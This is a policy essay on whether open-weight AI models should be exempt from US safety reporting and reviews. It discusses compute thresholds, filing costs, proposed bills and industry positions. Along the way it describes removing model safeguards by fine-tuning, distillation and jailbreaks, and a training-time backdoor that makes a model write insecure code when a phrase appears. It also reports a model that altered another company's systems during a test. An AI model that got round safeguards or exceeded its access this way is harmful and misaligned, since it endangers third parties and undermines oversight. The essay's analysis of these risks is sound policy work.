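Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a ban on open models as a class but doesn't think they should be exempt from safety reviews. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that companies should reduce the foreseeable risks of their models to an acceptable level. He considers publishing the weights a separate business decision and sees no reason why it should excuse companies from that responsibility.

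MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, altered another company's internal systems during a cybersecurity test after a contractor's configuration error gave it internet access. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He argues that it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from the testing that version 1.1 should go through just because Meta intends to give it away.

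Testing the published version of an open model helps officials predict accidents, because many businesses will run the model much as its developer published it. The argument that testing is pointless assumes that the danger comes from people who modify the model, but in this example no criminal had modified Muse Spark 1.1.

On deliberate misuse, MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning and distillation. He concludes that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison is partly right, but open and closed models differ considerably in what happens after the safeguards are removed.

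Casper and colleagues note that researchers in several studies removed a closed model's safeguards through the company's own fine-tuning service. But the modified model stays on the company's servers. The company can screen the customer's training examples, monitor the model's behavior and delete the model. Screening is unreliable because a customer can disguise harmful examples, but the company may still notice a problem when it monitors the model.

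Distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, comes closer to an open release because the original developer can't monitor or recall the copy. But the original model keeps its safeguards, and the copy learns only from the answers those safeguards allow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so far behind in hacking. Perhaps Fable's safeguards blocked the answers K3 would have needed to learn from. This is speculative, since it relies on an accusation, and K3 would also have scored badly if Moonshot had given it little training in security.

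Users can also get past a closed model's safeguards with carefully worded requests. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could still do this with every model it tested, but that it took 40 times longer than two years earlier. The developer of a closed model can keep strengthening its safeguards after release, while the developer of an open model can only improve the next one.

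MacCarthy's comparison therefore supports including open models in a safety review, but not giving them an identical one. If officials tested an open and a closed model with their safeguards on, the two could get the same score and pose very different risks a month later. It would be fairer to apply one standard to the risk that remains after foreseeable modifications. Open developers would find that standard harder to meet because they can't count on monitoring or later corrections.

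MacCarthy also argues that mandatory reviews would have no force unless the government banned models that failed them, and he expects hosting sites and cloud companies to make such a ban enforceable. Even without a ban, a review could be useful, because defenders would learn from the test results what to prepare for.

### Safeguards that survive a download

Some safeguards last much longer than others once the weights are public:

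| Safeguard | What happens after release |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and account suspension | Work only for customers of the developer's own service |
| Filters supplied alongside the model | Users can switch them off |
| Training to refuse requests | A little further training often removes it |
| Training designed to resist tampering | Fails within several hundred steps in outside tests |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Withstood 10,000 steps in one study of biology |
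| Watermarks in the weights | Can help investigators identify a model, but don't prevent misuse |

UK AISI says that filters users can switch off can still prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misusers and give businesses something to build into their products. Against a determined attacker, the most promising measure in the table is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If a model never learned something, further training can't uncover it, and the attacker has to teach it from scratch.

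O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with language models they trained from scratch. They first searched the training documents for terms associated with dangerous biology. About 92 percent of the documents in the main phase of training contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In one version of the method, a small AI classifier then screened the remaining documents from the final phase of training to select which to remove. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training.

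The researchers then tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge outside biology.

To imitate an attacker, the researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Filtering also held up when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The added safeguards quickly stopped working, but the filtered models learned nothing more about dangerous biology. This matters for businesses that adapt a model to their own work, because they could disable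 an added safeguard by accident.

Ten thousand steps isn't a large barrier in absolute terms. The attack took less than a day on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. The harmless collection and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one might require rarer expertise.

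Filtering also did not stop the models from answering the questions when the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer, as a search tool might. Another safeguard helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood supplied passages and further training together. An attacker who can find the right passage could read it without a model, so this weakness may not help them much. It would help more if the model could combine many passages into a plan, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how well a large model can do that in a field left out of its training data.

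These models were also tiny by the standards of federal rules. They had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens:

C = 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22

That is about one 4,400th of the 10^26 threshold, so the result may not apply to the models a federal rule would cover. Some evidence suggests that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn medicine as well as an unfiltered model. But Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI's researchers tried one form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Larger models may also work out dangerous facts from harmless material.

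The *Deep Ignorance* result suggests that release is a late stage for regulators to intervene. Developers have to filter the data before or during training, so fixing a problem found in the finished model may require an expensive new training run. A rule could instead require developers to report their filtering plans when they start training, much as Biden's 2023 order required them to report other details of their training runs. Officials would still need to test the finished model after further training, since a plan to filter doesn't show that the filtering worked.

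### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried something similar on a much larger model, K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of K3 with much more training after the initial run. During this work, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at hacking. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Before releasing the weights, the company removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

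It then measured the effect on an in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
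| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. They also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but that will hardly matter to an attacker who can easily try again or move on to another flaw.

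The effect was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, likely for several reasons. The company filtered only the data used after K3's initial training. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming far more than dangerous biology overlaps with general knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list such overlapping skills as an open question for filtering. Finally, the test supplied the source code and a hint, so it relied less on what the model remembered. The comparison used the model as released, so it doesn't measure how easily someone could restore the missing skill with further training.

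A federal rule that excused any developer that filtered its training data would have excused K3.1 Pro, which scored 81 percent. Officials should therefore give credit for the result, not the method. Moonshot's comparison is also a good candidate for a reporting rule, and Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison. Outsiders can test the released weights, but only the developer has the unfiltered version, so nobody else can measure how much the filtering achieved.

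Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It argued that K3.1 Pro met this aim because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still ahead. This test compares an open model with closed ones whose developers can still monitor and suspend users, and it would allow more dangerous releases as those closed models improve. The cuts look better when K3.1 Pro is compared with DeepSeek's open model, since they moved it from above that model to below it. An official applying a fixed capability threshold would have to decide whether 81 percent was too high for a model that anyone could download and keep, and might well have given the same answer at 90.5 percent.

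## What would reporting cost open developers, and what would the government learn?

Moonshot chose to publish its comparison of K3.1 Pro with and without the security data. A reporting rule would require some disclosures of this kind. Opponents argue that such a rule would burden small open developers, that these developers couldn't comply once strangers had the weights, and that publishing a model is disclosure enough.

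### Who would have to report

A rule that starts at 10^26 operations would cover very few open-weight developers. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, so:

C = 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

That is 3 percent of the threshold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training of DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or between 2.2 and 3.7 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 30 to 50 percent of their peak speed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about ten times as much computing as any of these.

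The open models of 2026 are harder to place. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives the active parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with only 23 billion active parameters that came first or second among open models on most coding and agentic tests. The table assumes 50 trillion training tokens for each of these three models, about three times as many as K2 had.

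| Model | Active parameters | Training compute | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 5.1 billion | 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^24 | 3,270 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 520 trillion |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 37 billion | 4 × 10^24 | 450 trillion |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) | 23 billion | 6.9 × 10^24 (assumed data) | 725 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 1.5 × 10^25 (assumed data) | 340 trillion |
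| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 3.1 × 10^25 (assumed data) | 160 trillion |

K3 is the only model in the table that might be close to the threshold. The 50 trillion training tokens assumed for it give the same ratio of data to active parameters as K2. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that this ratio had been growing 3.1-fold a year in open models. One more year of growth would give K3 about 156 trillion tokens and 9.7 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold before counting any reinforcement learning. That estimate is probably too high, since Moonshot would have needed ten times as much data as it used for K2. Still, whether K3 crosses the threshold depends heavily on the number of training tokens, which nobody can read from the weights.

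Much of the difference between open and closed models is due to money. Epoch AI estimates that many open developers have around a tenth of the computing power of the leading closed ones. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The paper projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. These figures include closed models and count each large training run once, however many versions the developer makes from it.

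The open models most likely to pass the threshold seem to be those that a large company first sold as a closed service and later published. xAI has done this with earlier Grok models, and Meta plans to do it with Muse Spark. Small laboratories and universities would rarely publish a model that passes the threshold.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The first objection has proved correct, since officials would have received no reports on R1 or K2 under a 10^26 threshold. But the developers of those models would also have had no reporting to do, which weakens the second objection. At this threshold, an exemption for open weights would excuse almost nobody today. It would matter more if open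 developers' training runs grew, or if Congress chose a different test, such as the 10 million monthly downloads in the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act.

### The cost of filing

The best official estimate comes from the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024). The department expected the survey to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. With 15 companies, each would need about 333 hours a year, which would cost roughly $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour for lawyers and engineers.

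A training run above the threshold costs far more. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* converts training compute into dollars using the chip's peak speed, among other things. An H100's peak is 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that and pays $2 an hour for each chip (both assumptions), a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours:

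10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7.0 × 10^7 hours

7.0 × 10^7 × $2 ≈ $140 million

The filing cost is about 0.05 percent of the $140 million cost of the final training run. Agencies can underestimate paperwork, but even a filing cost ten times higher would be only about half a percent. The developer's total spending would also be larger, because companies typically use more computing power on experiments than on the final run.

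The department's estimate leaves out the cost of testing. Its questions concerned the results of tests a company had already run, so a developer that had run none could have said so. A rule requiring new tests would cost more. For instance, the harmless biology texts and questions behind *Deep Ignorance* cost over $200,000 to make, although other developers could reuse them.

Deadlines might trouble a small organisation more than the total number of hours. The proposal gave a developer 30 days for its first answers, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days, extendable on request, to clarify one. After reporting a training run, the developer would also have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. The proposal defined "company" to include universities, research centres and "any other organized group of persons". A volunteer collaboration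 with no legal staff could have struggled to meet a seven-day deadline, although it would have needed $140 million of computing before the rule applied to it.

The cost objection is much stronger for people who modify existing models. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning with 10^22 operations costs about $14,000, so a $67,000 filing would cost nearly five times as much as the fine-tuning. The FRONTIER Act might impose a duty on such a person, and the AI Incident Reporting Act sometimes would. Congress could apply these duties only when the modifier's own contribution meets a set minimum, which would help people who build on open models without exempting the companies that make them.

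### Duties that continue after release

Some duties end when a developer publishes the weights, while others require control over the model that the developer no longer has. The table applies this distinction to the FRONTIER Act, using the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives. "Larger developers" are those in the middle and top tiers.

| Duty | Who has it | Can an open developer carry it out? |
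|---|---|---|
| Publish a report by the day of release | Every covered developer | Yes |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | Every covered developer | Only for incidents it learns about |
| Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit | Larger developers | Yes |
| Explain how it protects unpublished weights | Larger developers | Yes |
| Summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months | Larger developers | Yes |
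| Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety work | The top tier only | Yes, but it can't correct copies already downloaded |
| Suspend a model under an emergency order | Any covered developer that receives one | Only on systems it controls |
| Control versions that strangers have modified | Nobody | No |

A small laboratory just above the compute threshold would have only the first two duties, plus the emergency suspension if it received an order. A single training run costing $140 million is far below the middle tier's $1 billion spending test. So the claim that open developers can't comply is mostly wrong for this bill, especially for small developers.

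A very large open developer could comply with the rules on licensed assessments even when an assessment comes too late to remove the risk. Suppose Meta publishes a model, and six months later the assessor finds its safeguards inadequate. Meta would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the problem. It could improve the next version and stop distributing the old one, but it couldn't repair the copies people had already downloaded. The bill would penalise Meta for failing to respond, but not for giving this answer.

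Incident reports also become less complete after an open release, because the people who notice a problem may have no contact with the developer. The bill partly addresses this by letting any member of the public report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, so a hospital running a downloaded model could report a failure itself. But the department could ignore the hospital's report, because the bill only requires it to review reports from developers. For open models, users are likely to be the better source, so it would make sense to require officials to review their reports too.

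Nobody could reasonably expect a developer to supervise every modified copy. According to Counterpoint Research, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, and that count includes only publicly shared copies. Spending one hour checking each model would take more than 22 times the hours that the Commerce Department estimated for its entire reporting rule.

### California's two attempts

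California's legislature debated this question in 2024 when it considered SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model completely. Open developers feared that early drafts extended this duty to copies on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill to limit the duty to models the developer controlled.

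In August, after the amendment, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete. This exaggerated the shutdown duty as amended, but the bill still required open developers to take reasonable care to prevent modified versions of their models from causing critical harm, unless the person who modified the model had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Almost all fine-tuning falls below that, so the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly every version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

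A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which left out the shutdown requirement and focused on disclosure. Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

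SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, but its drafters seem to have considered them. Its security provision applies to "unreleased" weights, and unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so an open developer would find California's definition easier to apply. The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 suggests that legislators can address the objection that some duties are impossible to meet by removing those duties, without exempting open models from the rest.

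The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for frontier models. If Congress kept this provision and added an exemption for open weights, open developers would probably escape both the federal reporting duties and those in SB 53.

### What the weights leave out

Downloading an open-weight model does not reveal its training data, the developer's own test results, how well the developer protected the training process, or what other models the developer runs internally.

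Kimi K3 shows how much outsiders' knowledge of a model depends on what its developer volunteers. At the launch in July 2026, Moonshot published results from 35 tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) notes that none of them covered hacking, biology, chemistry or any other safety topic. Moonshot later reported hacking results. According to *Kimi K3*, a newsletter's summary of the company's technical report, the model found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software but failed to produce a working attack in 75 percent of tests that involved taking control of an operating system.

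That information is useful, and its publication suggests that developers will sometimes disclose such results without being forced to. But Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the technical report came out on the same day as the weights, so readers could not act on the results before the release. The training data stayed private, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

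Under the 2024 proposal, developers would have reported several things that can't be learned by downloading a model. The Federal Register lists plans for future training runs and the results of model tests covering biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The department wanted this information partly so that the government could prepare for foreign adversaries or other groups using such models. It also wanted to know how each developer protected the training process from interference.

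That last question matters for open models too, because an intruder could tamper with a model during training, for example by adding data that makes it write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Everyone who downloaded the model would then receive the flaw, and testers who didn't know the phrase might never find it. Security before release may therefore matter more for a widely used open model, even though theft matters less because the weights are free.

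Released weights also don't show which models a developer uses internally. Someone who examined only the weights of K3.1 Pro could not tell that Moonshot had also trained a version that was better at hacking. The FRONTIER Act's regular summaries of internal risk could reveal such a model to officials, but only if the developer was in one of the higher tiers.

### Could outsiders do the testing instead?

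Defenders of an exemption can reply that independent tests are better evidence than a developer's account of its own model. Outsiders can test open weights without the developer's permission, fine-tune them as an attacker would, and publish results that others can repeat. This is probably right for measuring what a released model can do. The evidence that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 lacked effective safeguards came from SaferAI and Anthropic, not from their developer.

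A university could afford the hardware to run K3 for a few weeks. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card says it stores them in a four-bit format, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. The eight Nvidia H200 chips in a standard server hold only about 1.1 terabytes between them, but two servers would be enough and would cost about $1,150 a day at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The university would have more trouble finding people who can judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work, and it couldn't use the government's classified cyber tests at all.

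Outside testing also usually starts after the weights are released. The British and American institutes could test K3 before then only because Moonshot chose to offer it as a service first. Another developer could publish the weights on the first day, when only its own staff and any testers it had invited would have results.

The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers from knowingly making false statements in their reports, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It would also require reports to be machine-readable so that others can check their claims. Outsiders can repeat a developer's tests on an open model using the same weights, while most can check a closed model only as far as the developer's service allows. A reporting rule should therefore produce more reliable information about open models than about closed ones, which is a reason to include open models.

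The government would learn little, however, from the report the bill requires of small developers. The report must contain risk assessments "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue", but only larger developers need a framework. A small laboratory without one could apparently publish a report with no dangerous-capability tests. The rest would be details such as a contact method, release date, supported languages and intended uses, most of which already appear on an ordinary download page. For these developers, the claim that publishing a model already discloses everything in the report is nearly true. Congress could fix this by requiring every covered developer to state which dangerous capabilities it tested for and what it found, or that it tested for none.

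### Reports due before the decision to publish

An exemption for open models is hard to apply when the developer hasn't decided whether the model will be open. Under the 2024 proposal, a notice due on April 15 would have covered any large training run planned up to October 15. The developer might not choose how to release the model until months after the run finished.

Companies also change their plans for releasing models. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024. According to Epoch AI, Meta later reportedly considered keeping its largest Llama 4 model closed and seemed set to close its next generation too, then said it would eventually offer open versions. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1. If a promise to publish were enough for an exemption, a developer could promise to publish, skip the report during training and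 then sell the model as a closed service. An exemption granted only after publication would come too late to save the developer any work.

A deadline at release avoids much of this problem, but not all of it. Moonshot AI launched K3 as a service 11 days before the deadline that its *Kimi K3* (2026) set for releasing the weights. During those 11 days, K3 was a closed model whose weights Moonshot had publicly promised to release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a covered developer in this position would have to file its first report at launch, whatever it planned to do next, and publishing the weights could then require a second. The second report would be reasonable if the first assessment had relied on safeguards that users could now remove. A single report covering both steps could avoid the duplication.

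### Publishing to avoid a duty

An exemption could also encourage a developer to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed. This is unlikely if the only benefit is avoiding a report, because a company that has spent $140 million on a model would save only $67,000 by giving the weights away.

The incentive to publish a closed model's weights grows as the duties on it become more expensive and the model becomes less valuable. Suppose an older closed model earns $2 million a year, and the audits and assessments that apply to it cost $3 million. If publishing the weights ended those duties, the company would save money even if it lost every customer. Many such models would be well behind the frontier and add little risk. But the exemption would reward an irreversible step, and the company would have the most reason to take it just after an assessor found a problem that was expensive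 to fix.

A developer might also publish a weaker version of a model and claim that the exemption covers the stronger version it sells. To prevent this, an exemption would have to apply only to the exact weights that the public can download. The company's other models and its internal use would remain subject to the rule.

The FRONTIER Act slightly discourages companies from opening closed models, because doing so can create a reporting duty. Even a small reporting cost might deter a company from donating an old model to researchers, since the gift brings in no revenue. A short form for models well below the current frontier would remove most of that cost. Exempting open models from a restriction rule would encourage companies to publish weights much more than exempting them from reporting would. If a company faced a 90-day suspension of a closed model but could release the weights without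 review, it could lose months of sales by keeping the model closed.

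## Are economic benefits and Chinese competition reasons for an exemption?

Filing a report would cost an open developer little, but a rule that delayed or blocked a release could keep a cheap, useful model from many businesses. The economic argument for an exemption therefore applies mostly to restrictions, not reporting. Supporters of an exemption add that American rules would mainly hold back American developers, because Chinese companies would keep releasing capable models.

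### The July 2026 letter

The dispute became urgent when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distilling American models. Twenty-five companies signed a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on July 24. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that it had 235 signatories by August 2.

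The letter Microsoft organised compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. It argues that a business can run a small, specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when a task needs one. Any company may host or adapt the same weights, so cloud providers, chip makers and software firms must compete for customers. Those customers also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

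The letter also argues that open weights improve security because outside researchers can examine them, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. If attackers use advanced AI, the signatories argue, defenders need comparable models to find flaws and simulate attacks. They add that relying on a few closed models would leave a country with single points of failure. They concede that modified copies are hard to trace, but oppose prohibition and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas.

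The administration had made several of these arguments in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan says start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can use them to keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments. It also says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become world standards in business and research, and the administration wanted those standards to be American. The plan proposes measures such as making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to obtain. It does not propose exempting open developers from reporting, and it asks CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

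### Evidence of the benefits

The best evidence of an economic benefit is the low price of Chinese models. *Red Lines* (2026), a Center for a New American Security report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation, found that these models cost as little as one seventeenth of the price of similar American ones on marketplaces such as OpenRouter. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains part of the difference. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and competition among these companies pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

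A price of one seventeenth doesn't mean that the customer's bill falls by that much. Suppose the cheaper model needs twice as many tokens for each attempt and succeeds half as often. Its advantage on each finished task is then:

17 ÷ (2 × 2) = 4.25

That is still a large saving for a company that answers millions of customer messages, although staff also have to find and correct the extra failures. Seventeen is the maximum, so the saving on many tasks would be smaller.

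Open weights also make some research easier. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's service. Before K3's weights were public, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their hacking tests on it because of how Moonshot hosted it. Hugging Face's defence against a break-in shows that defenders can benefit from open weights too, though The Decoder notes that the defence took real effort.

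### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

Many of the signatories make money when other people use open models:

| Signatories | What they sell | What they gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Chips | Everyone who runs a model needs hardware |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Cloud computing and access to models | More models to offer on their servers |
| Together AI, Fireworks AI | Hosting for open models | Products they didn't have to develop |
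| Meta, Mistral, Reflection | AI models, including open ones | Freedom to publish |
| DoorDash, Uber, Spotify | Consumer services | Cheaper AI and more suppliers |

Non-profits such as EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation also signed, and they have much less money at stake. OpenAI's motives are less clear. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) placed the two companies on the same side of the debate and noted that closed developers stand to benefit when open models face more scrutiny. But OpenAI signed within days, as did Google, even though both companies offer mostly closed models (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)).

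Amazon has interests on both sides. It has put tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic, but its Bedrock service sells open-weight models as well as Claude, so a narrower catalogue would hurt its business, as The State of AI points out. Capital Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open-weight models* reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, signed the letter but said parts of it needed "further definition over time".

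The signatories' interests are a reason to check their claims, but not to dismiss them. A chip maker can profit from open weights and still be right that they lower prices. Claims by closed developers who favour regulation need the same scrutiny. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

### Anthropic's position

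Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post that Anthropic published on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

On security, the letter suggests that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years. In that case, giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time would favour the attackers.

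Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends). He says testing should determine whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it.

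This position allows open publication but not an exemption for open weights. It could also become a restriction, depending on what happens to a model that fails testing. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain if testing slowed its open competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* points out that in June, after the government cut off Anthropic's most powerful model, the company made the letter's argument on its own behalf.

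### Do the benefits count against reporting?

Most of the letter's reasons are weak arguments against requiring a report. A business that downloads a model pays the same price whether or not the developer has filed a report, and it can still adapt the model and keep its data private. If the report included useful test results, researchers and defenders would learn sooner which weaknesses to look for.

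Concern for competition gives some support to an exemption, because a fixed filing cost is a bigger burden for a small company than for a large one. But the usual compute threshold already exempts nearly all small developers, and the filing cost is too small a share of the training cost to explain a price difference of even 1 percent.

The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A developer might cite this phrase against requirements to report hypothetical dangers. The phrase is a much weaker argument against incident reports, because officials can hardly respond to harms they haven't been told about. The letter calls for rigorous evaluation and red-teaming but doesn't mention reporting rules.

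Testing before release is a harder case. A two-week test that leaves the release decision to the developer would preserve almost all of the economic benefit. A six-month test would do more damage, since a competitor could publish a better model in the meantime. The letter's argument is strong when officials can stop a release indefinitely, because businesses then have to do without the model and don't know when they might get it.

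### The argument from China

The letter does not name China, but many people in Washington argue for open weights because Chinese companies already supply them. Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that more American open models were key to countering Chinese AI.

One argument for an exemption is that restrictions could limit legitimate users more than attackers. Suppose attackers can choose among ten open models of similar ability, eight of them Chinese and two American. If a rule stopped both American releases, attackers would still have eight substitutes, so misuse would barely fall. But a hospital that wanted to run an American model on its own computers would have none to choose from. If it used a Chinese model instead, the rule might have increased its security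 risks.

The argument from Chinese competition is a version of the marginal-risk argument that assumes Chinese releases will continue whatever the US government does. It works only if Chinese models are about as useful to attackers as American ones, the rule reduces American releases, and Chinese companies keep publishing their models.

### How much American companies use Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are widely used in the United States, though the exact share is uncertain. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated this use for seven months. They looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies had used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.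 DoorDash also signed the letter.

The committees found that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American models, and that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want. The three companies were selected because they use Chinese models, so they are not a representative sample. Hugging Face's count of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen is broader, but it measures how many modified versions people publish, not how many businesses rely on the models.

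A precise count would be hard to produce because someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. A hospital that buys scheduling software may therefore be using Qwen without knowing it.

### What CAISI's tests found

CAISI has tested several Chinese models for the federal government. In November 2025 it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). In July it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

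The separate scores reveal more than the averages (all are percentages):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building working exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

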